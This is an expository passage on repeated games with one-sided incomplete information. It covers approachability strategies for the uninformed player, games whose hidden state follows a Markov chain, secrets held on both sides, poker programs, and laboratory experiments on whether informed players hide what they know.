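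The exact allowance leads to the attacker's strategy given earlier. If the network uses channel 1 at the first stage, the attacker concedes 2.5 in the state where channel 1 is high and 1.5 in the other. The new allowances are (2.25 − 0.7 × 2.5)/0.3 = 5/3 and (2.25 − 0.7 × 1.5)/0.3 = 4. The first equals what the attacker must concede per stage when channel 1 is known to be high, so they then play as if they knew it was high. Li and Shamma observe that an attacker whose allowance vector has unequal entries plays as if they thought one state more likely, though the vector contains no probabilities.

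The proven error bound is the same as for the informed player, 2(1 − λ)*D*/λ, where *D* is the largest gap between the true value and the value of the cut-off game. The proof, however, assumes that the strategy starts from the best possible vector, which step 1 only approximates. An inexact start can add up to 2*D* to the error, raising the bound to 2*D*/λ. In the network game it adds nothing, because the error is equal in both states.

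### Games with no known end

The programs need a horizon or a discount factor. For the infinitely repeated game, David Blackwell's *approachability theorem* (1956) gives a strategy that needs neither. It applies to games with vector payoffs, in which a player tries to steer the average payoff vector into a target set. Here the target is the set of vectors that do not exceed an allowance *z*, now measured per stage.

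Pei (2021), in *Lecture 10*, states the theorem in the form needed. The uninformed player can hold the long-run average payoff to at most *z^k* in every state *k* if and only if

*p*·*z* ≥ *u*(*p*) for every belief *p*.

The condition is necessary because the informed player can always ignore the state. If *p*·*z* were below *u*(*p*) for some *p*, the informed player could earn more than *p*·*z* on average, with weights *p*, by doing so, and therefore more than *z^k* in at least one state *k*.

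When the condition holds, the uninformed player does the following at each stage.

1. Work out the average concession so far in each state.
2. If no average exceeds its allowance, play anything.
3. Otherwise, take the excess in each state, counting zero where there is none, and scale the excesses so that they add up to 1. Call the result *q*.
4. Play an optimal mixture of columns for the averaged matrix *M*(*q*).

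(Pei's slides instead require *q* to be perpendicular to the excess, which must be a slip.) The weights *q* look like a belief and the player uses them like one, but the player computes them from the accounts, without assuming anything about the informed player.

The proof bounds the total excess over *t* stages, which is *t* times the vector of average excesses. The mixture in step 4 concedes at most *u*(*q*) on average under the weights *q*, and *u*(*q*) is at most *q*·*z*, so a new stage adds nothing in the direction of the existing excess. Only the component perpendicular to that excess can lengthen it, so the squared length of the total grows by at most *R*² per stage, where *R* is the greatest possible distance between a stage's concessions and *z*. After *t* stages the total excess is at most *R*√*t*, and the average excess at most *R*/√*t*, whatever rows the informed player has chosen.

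To choose *z*, the uninformed player draws a line that touches cav *u* at the prior and never goes below it, and takes the line's heights at the two ends as the allowance. Because the line is never below *u*, the player can keep to this allowance, and its average under the prior is cav *u*. This gives the uninformed player's half of the cav *u* theorem, with a strategy that requires solving only one small matrix game per stage. For Games A, B and C with an even prior, the allowances are (1/4, 1/4), (0, 0) and (1, 1).

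In Game A, the optimal column mixture for *M*(*q*) plays Left with probability 1 − *q*, where *q* is the weight on α. The table shows the first four stages against an informed player who alternates rows.

| Stage | Average conceded so far (α, β) | Weight *q* on α | Probability of Left | Row | Conceded now (α, β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | any | 1/2 | Top | 1/2, 0 |
| 2 | 1/2, 0 | 1 | 0 | Bottom | 0, 1 |
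| 3 | 1/4, 1/2 | 0 | 1 | Top | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1/2, 1/3 | 3/4 | 1/4 | Bottom | 0, 3/4 |

The rule swings widely in the early stages and takes time to settle. For Game A, *R* is about 0.79, so with an even prior the bound on the average payoff after 100 stages is about 0.31, while the value of the 100-stage game is less than 0.256. A player who knows the length of the game and can compute the dual strategy has a better guarantee.

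When the prior is uneven, the allowance differs between the states. If α has probability 9/10 in Game A, the line that touches *u* at that prior gives an allowance of 0.01 in α and 0.81 in β, which averages 0.09. The uninformed player is almost fully protected in the likely state but accepts heavy losses in the unlikely one.

Laraki and Sorin connect this method to the dual game. In the *n*-stage game, the uninformed player can keep to an allowance *z* per stage exactly when *p*·*z* is at least *v_n*(*p*) for every *p*. As *n* grows, *v_n* falls to cav *u*. A linear function of *p* is at least cav *u* everywhere exactly when it is at least *u* everywhere, so in the limit the condition becomes Blackwell's, that *p*·*z* is at least *u*(*p*) for every *p*.

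Others have applied the method beyond the basic model. Flesch, Laraki and Perchet (2016), in *Approachability of convex sets in generalized quitting games*, extend it to stochastic games with quitting actions, and mention designing strategies for the uninformed player as a standard use of the theory. *Approachability of convex sets in games with partial monitoring* describes a nearly optimal strategy for the uninformed player when players receive only random signals about each other's moves. Pei uses the theorem for games that are not zero-sum, where the uninformed player may need to punish the informed player without knowing the state.

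### Guessing the state from the payoffs

The uninformed player could also use the accounts more simply, by calculating how much the observed moves would have earned in each state and guessing that the true state is the one with the highest earnings. This heuristic needs no linear program and no assumed strategy.

Guessing the state works well against an informed player who takes the best payoff at each stage. In Game A, suppose the uninformed player plays the best column against the guessed state (Right for α, Left for β) and plays Right when the accounts are level. This greedy player then earns nothing in α and a total of 1 in β.

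But the heuristic guarantees nothing against an informed player who knows it. Such a player can alternate Bottom and Top in both states. Bottom meets Right at the first stage, which would have earned 1 in β, so the opponent guesses β and plays Left. Top then meets Left, which would have earned 1 in α, so the accounts are equal again. In either state, the informed player earns 1 at every second stage, an average of 1/2, and their moves reveal nothing about the state because they are the same in both. If the opponent breaks ties with a coin toss, the informed player can still earn 1/3 per stage. Both figures are above the 1/4 that Blackwell's rule would allow in the long run.

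Blackwell's rule also leans towards the state in which the rows have earned the most. But it leans in proportion to the excess over an allowance, as some no-regret learning rules do, instead of committing to a single guess. An informed player who builds up a false lead in one state therefore gains less from it, and the gain shrinks as the game goes on.

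## When the state changes or others hold secrets

In the model so far, chance draws the state once, no move changes it, both players see every move, and only one player has a secret. When one of these assumptions fails, the informed player can often still choose moves using a belief instead of the full history. But the belief then needs an extra updating step, or it has to describe more than the state.

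### A state that moves on its own

In Renault's *The value of Markov chain games with lack of information*, the state follows a *Markov chain*, a process in which the next state depends only on the present one, with fixed probabilities that both players know. The informed player learns the current state before each stage, while the uninformed player still sees only the moves.

The uninformed player now updates the belief twice per stage, first by applying Bayes's rule to the row, as before, and then by allowing for a possible change of state. Suppose that in Game A the state stays the same after each stage with probability 2/3 and switches with probability 1/3. If a row raises the belief in α to 3/4, the belief at the start of the next stage is 3/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 1/3 = 7/12. Even if the informed player reveals nothing, the belief drifts towards 1/2. An uninformed player who was certain of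 α assigns it probability 2/3 one stage later, then 5/9, then 14/27.

The only change to the recursive formula is that it evaluates the remaining stages at the belief after both updates, instead of at *p_s*. In the *n*-stage game, the informed player still has a security strategy that depends only on the current state, the belief and the stage number.

In the long run, however, it matters whether the state changes. When the state is fixed, the total expected squared change in the belief is bounded, so the belief must settle. When the state changes, the drift restores some of the opponent's uncertainty after every revelation, so the informed player can keep using the state forever. In the extreme case, a coin toss picks a new state at every stage, so knowing the last state doesn't help the opponent guess the next. The informed player then makes the greedy move in Game A every time and earns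 1/2 per stage.

Renault therefore separates using information from revealing it. A strategy reveals lasting information only if the opponent learns from it about the distant future of the chain. One of his examples has three states. States a and b change into each other with probability 1/3 per stage, while state c is permanent. Information about whether the chain is in c stays useful to the opponent, but information about whether it is in a or b soon goes out of date. If a and b are equally likely, the informed player can play Top in a and Bottom in b, and toss a coin in c. The choice of row then depends on the state but doesn't reveal whether the chain is in c.

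Renault proves that the infinitely repeated game has a value and, as in the fixed-state game, obtains it by concavification. Instead of *u*, he concavifies the value of an auxiliary game in which the informed player may not reveal anything of lasting importance. The auxiliary game also has infinitely many stages, so its value has no general formula.

In some chains, such as the 2/3 chain above, the effect of the starting state fades completely, so the long-run value is the same for every prior. The informed player can play a security strategy for a long block of stages, ignore the state for a short while until the belief has drifted back, and start again. The uninformed player can also restart a security strategy after each block.

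### Game A with a moving state

Let ρ be the *persistence* of the state, the probability that it stays the same from one stage to the next. Hörner, Rosenberg and colleagues (2006), in *On a Markov Game with Incomplete Information*, study Game A for different values of ρ. They need to consider only ρ ≥ 1/2, because the game's value is the same for ρ and 1 − ρ.

Since the uninformed player's best reply depends only on the belief, the informed player faces a one-person decision problem with the belief as its state. In the strategy Hörner and colleagues propose, when the belief in α is θ ≥ 1/2, the informed player plays Bottom in β, and in α plays Top with probability (1 − θ)/θ. When α is the less likely state, the states and rows swap roles. In both cases, "α and Top" and "β and Bottom" are equally likely, so the informed player's expected stage payoff is the same against either column. Among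 strategies with this property, this one gives the largest current payoff, regardless of what it reveals.

With ρ = 2/3 and a starting belief of 1/2, the belief at the beginning of a stage is always 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3. At 1/2, the informed player makes the greedy move, earns 1/2 and moves the belief to 2/3 or 1/3. At 2/3, they earn 1/3. Top occurs with probability 1/3, reveals α and leaves the next belief at 2/3, while Bottom returns the belief to 1/2. Play at 1/3 mirrors play at 2/3. In the long run, the belief is 1/2 in two-fifths of stages, so the average payoff is 2/5 × 1/2 + 3/5 × 1/3 = 2/5.

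The opponent can hold the payoff to this level by remembering only the last row played. After Top they play Right with probability 2ρ/(4ρ − 1), and after Bottom they play Left with the same probability, which is 4/5 when ρ = 2/3. This limits the long-run average payoff to ρ/(4ρ − 1) whenever ρ is at least 1/2. Hörner and colleagues show that their strategy for the informed player earns exactly this amount when ρ is between 1/2 and 2/3, so both strategies are optimal in that range.

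The table gives long-run averages. The figures for ρ = 3/4 and 0.9 come from the series that Hörner and colleagues derive for their strategy.

| Persistence | Toss a coin | Always make the greedy move | Strategy of Hörner and colleagues | Upper limit ρ/(4ρ − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2/3 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 3/4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.353 | 0.375 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.248 | 0.346 |
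| 1 (fixed state) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.333 |

When the persistence ρ is above 2/3, a single row no longer determines which state the uninformed player should think more likely. At ρ = 0.7, for instance, playing Bottom at belief 0.7 lowers the belief only to about 0.53. Bressaud and Quas therefore construct strategies for the uninformed player that depend on every row played since the last one that revealed the state. Every reply to the informed player's strategy is a best reply, so to prove that strategy optimal they need only find one strategy for the uninformed player against which the informed player cannot do better. They find such a strategy for every ρ up to about 0.719. At about 0.7328 they find a better strategy for the informed player, and their numerical tests suggest that the original first stops being optimal between 0.732 and 0.733. It is optimal again at an isolated ρ near 0.7589,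 where only four beliefs occur and the value of the game is about 0.348.

At a persistence of 0.9 the strategy does worse than a coin, because it takes the largest present payoff and ignores how long a revelation will help the opponent. Policy improvement takes this into account. Suppose the baseline is to ignore the state from the next stage on. If a row moves the belief to a distance *d* from 1/2, that distance shrinks by a factor of 2ρ − 1 at each stage. The baseline then earns less than it would from belief 1/2, by a total of *cd*², where

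*c* = (2ρ − 1)² / (1 − (2ρ − 1)²).

With ρ = 2/3, *c* is only 1/8, and perpetual policy improvement starting from belief 1/2 makes the same moves as the optimal strategy. With ρ = 0.9, *c* is 16/9. At belief 1/2 the player then tilts the coin by only 9/64, about 0.14, and is guaranteed at least the baseline's 1/4 per stage.

### Sliding and splitting

The one-stage details matter less when stages are short. *Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Rainer and Solan, 2019) solves the discounted two-state game in the limit as the time between stages goes to zero. The probability that the state switches between stages and the weight of each stage also go to zero. In this limit, the informed player's payoff at each moment is *u* at the current belief, and the player chooses how the belief moves, subject to the drift.

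The solution divides the beliefs into two kinds of interval. In the first kind, the informed player reveals nothing, and the belief drifts towards its resting point *p**, the long-run share of time that the chain spends in α. The informed player keeps the belief out of the second kind. If the prior lies inside one of these intervals, the player splits it between the two ends. If the belief reaches the edge of one and would drift inside, the player holds it there by revealing a little at a time, until a random signal makes it jump to the far end.

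An equation identifies the beliefs where the player lets the belief slide. Let μ be the discount rate divided by the sum of the two switching rates. Where the graph of the value *v* curves,

*v*′(*p*) (*p* − *p**) + μ (*v*(*p*) − *u*(*p*)) = 0.

The graph is straight on the avoided intervals. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues turn this description into an algorithm that finds the intervals in finitely many steps. The resulting strategy is nearly optimal in the original game when the stages are short enough.

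They apply it to a version of Game A in which α can turn into β but β is permanent. The informed player reveals nothing, and the belief in α declines to 0. If the switching rate equals the discount rate, the equation gives *v*(*p*) = *p*/2 − *p*²/3. With an even prior, the game is worth 1/6, compared with 1/4 when the state is fixed and the players are very patient.

Game C shows how a player holds a belief in place. Suppose that its state switches with probability 1/10 after each stage, in either direction, and that the belief in α is 3/4. The drift lowers it to 0.7, inside the interval from 1/4 to 3/4, where *u* is below 1. The informed player splits 0.7 back into 3/4 with probability 9/10 and 1/4 with probability 1/10. To do so after playing Top, they play Top again with probability 27/28 in α and 3/4 in β. After playing Bottom, they do the same with the states and rows exchanged. The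 belief is at 3/4 or 1/4 at every stage, so the player still guarantees 1 per stage, the long-run value when the state is fixed, but they must draw a new signal at each stage instead of only once.

### Patience and the starting belief

In the fixed-state game, the discounted value never rises when the players become more patient. *On the Monotonicity and Rate of Convergence of the Markovian Persuasion Value* (December 2025) extends this result to Renault's games, provided that the prior is a stationary distribution of the chain, meaning that the chain's transitions leave it unchanged. The paper first proves the result for Bayesian persuasion in which the state changes over time and the sender sends a signal at each stage.

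The proof replaces discounting with a probability λ, at each stage, that the receiver forgets all past signals. Because the prior is a resting distribution, the receiver's belief then returns to it and the situation starts afresh. A stretch between two such erasures reaches its *t*-th stage with probability (1 − λ)^(*t*−1), which is proportional to that stage's weight in the discounted game, so the sender's average payoff per stage is the discounted value. A larger λ makes the receiver forget more often, and the proof shows that this cannot hurt the sender.

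From other priors, patience can help. In Game A with a persistence of 2/3, an informed player whose opponent knows the first state earns nothing at the first stage but 2/5 per stage in the long run. With an even prior, the informed player can earn 1/2 at the first stage, and the long-run average is again 2/5. The paper cites a general result by Ehud Lehrer and its author for chains that can get from any state to any other. Take the value of the game when the opponent knows the first state, and average it over the possible first states, weighted by the resting distribution. This average never falls as patience grows.

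Together, the two results bound the gap between the discounted value and its long-run limit. If the effect of the starting state fades, the gap is at most of order λ log(1/λ). For a fixed state, the known bound is of order √λ, which is much larger when players are patient. It is not known whether either bound is the best possible.

### Moves that change the state

An informed player's moves may also change the state, as when an intruder takes over another machine in a network. After seeing the row played, the opponent updates the belief by Bayes's rule and then applies that row's transition probabilities. A row that leads to the same distribution over next states, whatever the current state, erases everything the opponent has learned. The informed player may therefore choose such a row even when its payoff is poor.

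The belief still suffices when the state changes, if the uninformed player does not influence the transitions. *The value of Repeated Games with an informed controller* shows that the long-run value exists if the informed player can deduce the current state and the opponent's signal, and the opponent's moves do not affect the distribution of the next state and signal. Li and Shamma extended their linear programs to this setting. The informed player needs the state, the belief and the stage number, and the uninformed player can use a vector of accounts, as in the fixed-state game.

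Jones's thesis extends policy improvement to games with changing states, using a minimally revealing baseline, which gives away as little about the state as possible. Policy improvement is guaranteed to do at least as well as the baseline, whichever baseline is used.

Dinah Rosenberg, Eilon Solan and Nicolas Vieille proved in 2004 that when the uninformed player controls the transitions, each player has a best long-run guarantee, but the two guarantees may differ. They differ in the following game, which is simpler than the general model. The state is α or β with equal probability and never changes, but the uninformed player can quit at any stage, which changes the payoffs from that stage on.

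| State | Top, before quitting | Bottom, before quitting | Every stage after quitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| β | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The uninformed player would like to quit in α and stay in β. The informed player can guarantee 3/4 by always playing Top in α and, in β, tossing a coin once to choose a row and playing that row at every stage. If the uninformed player sees Bottom, the state is β, and the payoff is at least 1 per stage. If they see Top, their belief in α is 2/3, and the expected payoff is 2/3 per stage whether they stay or quit. Bottom has probability 1/4, so the average is at least 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 2/3 = 3/4.

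No strategy guarantees more than 3/4 in the long run. An opponent who knows the strategy can wait until the belief has almost settled at some *p*. The opponent then loses at most about the larger of *p* and 1 − *p* per stage by staying, and 2(1 − *p*) by quitting. The smallest concave function above the smaller of these two losses equals 3/4 at the prior.

The opponent, however, cannot guarantee less than 1. For any strategy of the opponent, let *q* be the probability that they eventually quit if they see only Top. The informed player plays Top for long enough that, if the opponent is ever going to quit, they almost certainly have. In α the informed player then keeps playing Top and earns 1 − *q* on average. In β the informed player switches to Bottom and earns 2 if the opponent has quit and at least 1 otherwise, for an average of at least 1 + *q*. The average over the two states is therefore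 at least 1. The opponent can guarantee 1 by never quitting.

The two guarantees differ because each player wants to wait until the other has finished, as in the game of Castellon Koltun and colleagues, where the payoff depended on who played Left infinitely often. In a game with a known number of stages, the waiting has to end, so the value exists. Here it lies between 3/4 and 1 for every number of stages. The informed player in such a game can still choose moves based on the state, the belief, the stage number and whether the opponent has quit.

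### Signals that only one player sees

The informed player can calculate the opponent's belief because they know everything the opponent has seen. Suppose instead that the opponent in Game A misreads each row with probability 1/10, and that the informed player never learns what the opponent saw. If the informed player plays Top with probability 3/4 in α and 1/4 in β, the opponent's belief in α becomes 0.7 after seeing Top and 0.3 after seeing Bottom. After playing Top, the informed player knows only that this belief is 0.7 with probability 9/10 and 0.3 with probability 1/10. After ten stages, they would have to track a distribution over many possible beliefs. The long-run value still exists in Renault's games when the players observe moves imperfectly. Bressaud and Quas credit Neyman with proving this and showing that both players have optimal strategies.

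Gensbittel, Oliu-Barton and Venel (2012), in *Existence of the uniform value in repeated games*, ask how much better informed a player has to be for a belief to be enough. Their informed player need not know the state exactly, but must meet three conditions:

- the opponent's information adds nothing to what the informed player knows about the state;
- the informed player can compute the opponent's belief about the informed player's own belief;
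- the opponent's moves do not affect how that belief develops.

Under these conditions, the long-run value exists, and the informed player can choose moves using only their own belief about the state and the opponent's belief about that belief.

The opponent's belief about the state would not be enough on its own, as one of their examples shows. The example is a one-stage game with two equally likely states, α and β. The informed player is certain of α, certain of β or completely undecided, each with probability 1/3. The opponent receives one of two clues, which the informed player also sees. The table gives the chances out of 24 for two versions of the game.

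| Version | Clue | Informed player certain of α | Undecided | Certain of β | Opponent's belief in α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 8 | 2 | 2 | 3/4 |
| 1 | Second | 0 | 6 | 6 | 1/4 |
| 2 | First | 6 | 6 | 0 | 3/4 |
| 2 | Second | 2 | 2 | 8 | 1/4 |

Both players' beliefs about the state have the same distribution in the two versions. In α, the informed player's payoffs against Left and Right are 0 and 1 from Top, and 1 and 2 from Bottom. In β, they are 1 and 1/2 from Top, and 1 and 0 from Bottom. The informed player does best to play Top only when certain of β, and the opponent replies with Left after the first clue and Right after the second. The expected payoff is 7/8 in version 1 and 11/12 in version 2. After the second clue, for example, the opponent gains from Right only if the informed player is certain of β, and loses if they are certain of α. The opponent's belief about the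 state is 1/4 in both versions, but it does not show how often the informed player is certain of each state.

Gensbittel and colleagues also warn about irrelevant signals. Suppose each player receives a private signal that is unrelated to the state but correlated with the other's signal, and the informed player uses theirs to choose a move that changes the state without the opponent seeing. The opponent can then infer something about the move from their own signal, so the informed player can no longer compute what the opponent believes. The informed player can avoid this by ignoring such signals, and loses nothing by doing so under the three conditions.

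Kartik and Nayyar (2019), in *Upper and Lower Values in Zero-sum Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information*, consider games of fixed length in which each player may have private information and may influence the state. They divide what each player knows into a common part, which both know, and a private part. They imagine that at each stage each player announces a *prescription*, a rule that assigns a mixed move to every possible private part. Anyone who knows the common information and the past prescriptions can calculate the probabilities of the state and of both private parts. This *common-information belief* serves as the state of a new game, which they solve backward from the last stage.

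The new game differs from the original because the real players do not announce their prescriptions. Kartik and Nayyar prove that its upper and lower values lie between those of the original game. The backward calculation therefore gives the exact value when the original game has one, and otherwise a bound on what each player can guarantee. The calculation may take a great deal of computation. If the players have no common information, the belief has to cover both players' complete histories.

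The calculation is simpler when one player knows everything, including all that the other has seen. The other player then has no private information, so the common-information belief is just that player's belief about what the better-informed player knows. Kartik and Nayyar show that the better-informed player has an optimal strategy based on their private information and this belief, even if the other player's actions also affect the state. This does not conflict with the quitting game above, because their result is for games of fixed length.

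### Secrets on both sides

In the disarmament talks that led to the theory, each side knew only its own arsenal. Let *p* be the belief about the maximizing player's secret and *q* the belief about the minimizing player's, and suppose chance draws the two secrets independently. Let *u*(*p*, *q*) be the value of one stage in which both players ignore their own secrets. Aumann, Maschler and Stearns showed that the infinitely repeated game may then have no value. The maximizer can guarantee the amount obtained by first taking the largest convex function of *q* nowhere above *u*, and then the smallest concave function of *p* nowhere below that function. The minimizer can guarantee the amount obtained by doing the two operations in the opposite order, and the two amounts can differ.

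The values of the *n*-stage games nevertheless converge. Mertens and Zamir proved in the early 1970s that their limit *v* is the only function that satisfies two equations:

*v* = cav over *p* of min(*u*, *v*),

*v* = vex over *q* of max(*u*, *v*),

where vex is the counterpart of cav, the largest convex function nowhere above. Where *v* is greater than *u*, the first equation implies that the maximizer gains by splitting *p* between beliefs at which *v* is no greater than *u*. Where *v* is less than *u*, the minimizer gains by splitting *q*.

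The equations are easy to solve if the secrets concern two unrelated games played side by side. Then *u*(*p*, *q*) is a sum *f*(*p*) + *g*(*q*), *v* is cav *f* + vex *g*, and each player reveals as much of their own secret as they would if the other had none. When the payoffs depend on both secrets together, what one player should reveal depends on what the other has revealed. *The value of Markov Chain Games with incomplete information on both sides* (2012) extends the result to secrets that follow independent Markov chains. The limit still exists, and equations of the same form determine it, but with a different function *u*, as in Renault's game with one secret.

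The pair of beliefs determines the value, but neither player can choose moves from it without knowing the other's strategy. The dual game lets a player instead keep a belief about their own secret, which depends only on their own strategy, and an allowance for each possible secret of the other player. Bernard De Meyer and Alexandre Marino used the dual game to construct optimal strategies step by step for games of fixed length.

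Poker programs face the same problem. ReBeL, which Noam Brown and colleagues at Facebook published in 2020, works with a *public belief state*, the probabilities of each player's possible hands given the public play and the strategies both players are assumed to follow. A neural network trained by self-play estimates the value of each public belief state, so the program can look a few moves ahead instead of to the end of the hand. But the value at a belief does not determine a safe strategy, as the uninformed player's last stage in the two-stage Game A illustrates. A program that solves each situation afresh can therefore choose a strategy that is optimal for the assumed beliefs and still lose to an opponent who does not play as assumed. ReBeL's search improves a strategy over many rounds, and the program plays the strategy from a randomly chosen round. Brown and his colleagues proved that,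 because the opponent cannot predict which round it will be, the program's play is approximately optimal on average.

### Several uninformed opponents

An informed player may use the same secret against several opponents, as when a trader deals with two banks. If everyone sees all the moves, the opponents in every game learn what the player reveals in any one of them. Suppose the player plays Game A with one opponent and Game B with another, and the same state, with an even prior, governs both. If the two long games were separate, the player would hide the state in Game A, earning 1/4 per stage, and reveal it in Game B, losing nothing.

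When both opponents see both games, they share one belief, and *u* for the two games together is *p*(1 − *p*) − *p*(1 − *p*) = 0 at every belief. The player's long-run total is therefore 0. A player who hides the state loses in Game B what they gain in Game A, and a player who reveals it earns nothing in either game. If the stakes in Game B are halved, *u* is *p*(1 − *p*)/2, and the player should hide the state and accept the loss in Game B, for a total of 1/8. If the stakes in Game B are doubled, the player should reveal the state and give up the gain in Game A.

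Spillover of this kind never helps the informed player in the long run. The function cav *f* + cav *g* is concave and at least *f* + *g* everywhere, and cav(*f* + *g*) is the smallest such function, so cav(*f* + *g*) ≤ cav *f* + cav *g*.

If each opponent sees only their own game and the opponents do not share information, the informed player keeps a separate belief for each and can play the two games independently. The two beliefs can differ, but each must average to the prior and they must be consistent with each other. No strategy can make one opponent certain of α and the other certain of β, because at least one would be wrong, and an opponent who knows the strategy and updates correctly is never certain of a false state.

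## Opponents who do not play as modelled

Real opponents do not know the informed player's strategy, and many update their beliefs badly or not at all. By the worst-case argument, a security strategy still earns at least its guarantee against them, but it may earn much less than the player could get. Suppose the opponent in a long Game A with an even prior ignores the informed player's rows and chooses columns by coin toss. The greedy move would then earn twice as much per stage as choosing rows by coin toss, but it would reveal the state if the opponent turned out to be Bayesian.

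Poker programs face the same choice. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023) describes algorithms by Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm that risk only what the opponent has already lost through *gifts*, which are moves that earn them less than a best reply would. The program can use these accumulated gifts to play a riskier strategy while keeping its expected total at or above the value of the game. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) exploits weak opponents at almost no expected risk by combining minimax play with a learning rule. In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026), a program builds a counter-strategy from the frequencies of the opponent's moves, then computes its worst case before using it.

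These methods are harder to use when the secret lasts, because an informed player who reveals the state cannot hide it again, whereas each poker hand is a new deal. With 99 stages left in Game A, one greedy move gains 1/4 and risks almost 25. The coin also never collects a gift in Game A, because the opponent loses 1/4 whichever column they choose. Gifts do occur in Game C, where an opponent who plays Left after a first Top concedes 3 instead of 1.

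Exploiting an opponent is safer when the informed player's moves do not depend on the state. In Game A, for example, the informed player can alternate the rows against someone who guesses the state from the earnings. An opponent who notices the pattern can win a few stages but learns nothing about the state.

### A laboratory test

*Using or Hiding Private Information?* (Jacquemet and Koessler, 2011) reports an experiment run at the University of Strasbourg in 2007. Each pair of subjects kept the same roles and played twenty repeated games, four of each length from one to five stages. The two states were equally likely, and during play only one subject in each pair knew which was in force. Both saw all the moves, but they learned the payoffs only after the last stage, when the uninformed subject also learned the state. Subjects received one euro per point of their average score in three randomly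 chosen games.

Thirty-three pairs played Game A with its payoffs multiplied by ten. Another 23 pairs played the same game with neither subject informed. Eleven pairs played Game C with every payoff multiplied by 1.5 and then raised by 3. The last twelve pairs played a game in which the informed player should reveal the state at once. In state α, Top earns the informed player 6 against Left and 4 against Right. In state β, Bottom earns 4 against Left and 6 against Right. The other row always earns 0. The informed player can guarantee 4 per stage by revealing the state, but only 2.5 by hiding it.

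The table compares the informed subjects' average points per stage with the value of each game.

| Game | | 1 stage | 2 stages | 3 stages | 4 stages | 5 stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game A | Value | 5.00 | 3.75 | 3.33 | 3.21 | 3.07 |
| | Informed subjects | 4.62 | 3.14 | 3.53 | 3.09 | 2.65 |
| | Same role, not informed | 2.19 | 2.50 | 2.85 | 2.47 | 2.10 |
| Game C | Value | 6.00 | 4.50 | 4.50 | 4.50 | 4.50 |
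| | Informed subjects | 5.52 | 5.22 | 4.45 | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Revealing game | Value | 5.00 | 4.50 | 4.33 | 4.25 | 4.20 |
| | Informed subjects | 4.71 | 4.65 | 4.40 | 4.36 | 4.21 |

Only three of the fifteen averages, those for Game A with two stages and Game C with one and two stages, differ significantly from the game's value at the 5 percent level. Information never hurt the subjects who had it, though it could have in the longer versions of Game A, where always playing greedily against an attentive opponent earns less than ignoring the state.

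The close match is weaker evidence than it looks because the average for the two-stage games in Game A is uncertain by almost 0.6 points either way, so the test could easily miss a gap of half a point. Jacquemet and Koessler are more cautious in the abstract of their 2013 article than in their working paper. They report that payoffs did not always match the theory, but fell as the games grew longer and stayed between the long-run and one-stage values.

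The informed subjects' moves are more informative than their payoffs. The next table shows how often these subjects made the greedy move in Game A, and how often they would have made it under the security strategy in the working paper's appendix (averaged here over histories).

| Length | | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Stage 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Security strategy | 0.50 | 1.00 | | | |
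| | Observed | 0.89 | 0.98 | | | |
| 3 | Security strategy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | | |
| | Observed | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.95 | | |
| 4 | Security strategy | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 1.00 | |
| | Observed | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.98 | |
| 5 | Security strategy | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| | Observed | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.98 |

Subjects used their knowledge of the state too much at every stage before the last, but they used it less in longer games and at earlier stages, when revealing it would lower their payoff more. They did better when optimal play meant revealing something. In the revealing game they made the greedy move at least 94 percent of the time. In the middle of the longer versions of Game C they made it between 66 and 89 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent under the splitting strategy.

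The uninformed subjects did not take full advantage of how the informed subjects played. In the two-stage Game A, an opponent who knew the informed subjects' move frequencies could have held them to about 2.8 points per stage, compared with the 3.14 they earned, though chance could explain the difference. After seeing only greedy rows, the uninformed subjects earned 8.5 of the 10 points available, so they must have picked the losing column at least 15 percent of the time. After seeing only misleading rows, they earned just 3.8. In the two-stage Game C, they played Right a third of the time at the last stage, where most informed subjects made the greedy move, which earned 6 against Right.

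### Did the uninformed subjects update beliefs?

The experiment cannot settle this, because Jacquemet and Koessler did not ask subjects what they believed. After a run of Tops in Game A, a player using Bayes's rule would choose Right, but so would one who habitually answers the latest row or one who uses Jones's heuristic of guessing the state from the earnings. The uninformed subjects' payoffs depended on both the whole run of rows and the latest one, which seems to rule out pure habit but does not single out Bayes's rule. A Bayesian would also have given more weight to later rows, because informed subjects made the greedy move more often as a game went on.

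Pairs were fixed and the uninformed subjects learned the state after each game, so over twenty games they could find out how often their partner bluffed. This brings them closer to the opponent in the theory, who knows the informed player's strategy, but it mixes learning about the partner with updating beliefs about the state within a game. The prior was always 1/2, so the experiment did not test how play changes with the prior. It also did not test whether informed subjects respond to the history only through the belief, because the analysis of their row choices pools all histories.

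In experiments published in 1999 and 2000, Nick Feltovich found that informed subjects in a two-stage Game A rely too much on their knowledge of the state. Lee's later experiment, *Feigning ignorance for long-term gains* (2023), also examined beliefs. Subjects played a two-stage game of hide-and-seek in which one player could spy on the other's moves. Many spies failed to feign ignorance at the first stage, although doing so would have earned them more and they predicted their opponents' suspicion largely correctly. The players they spied on held correct beliefs and mostly gave the best reply.

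People can imitate ignorance when they have nothing to gain by using what they know. In *Pretending Not to Know*, 1,001 adults saw the solution to a game of Battleship or Hangman, then played as if they had not, and needed about as many guesses as players who really had not seen it. The difficulty in Game A may therefore be passing up an immediate gain. *Pooling or Fooling?*, by Feri, Meléndez-Jiménez and colleagues, reports an experiment with a zero-sum guessing game in which early movers who should have hidden their information distorted their guesses instead, and gained by it.

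### Opponents who learn from their payoffs

Many computer players do not keep beliefs about the state. A *no-regret algorithm* shifts probability towards the moves that would have done best so far, and in the long run its average payoff at least matches that of the best single move in hindsight. One of the best known, multiplicative weights, makes each move's probability proportional to an exponential function of the total payoff that move would have given so far. A number called the learning rate determines how fast it reacts.

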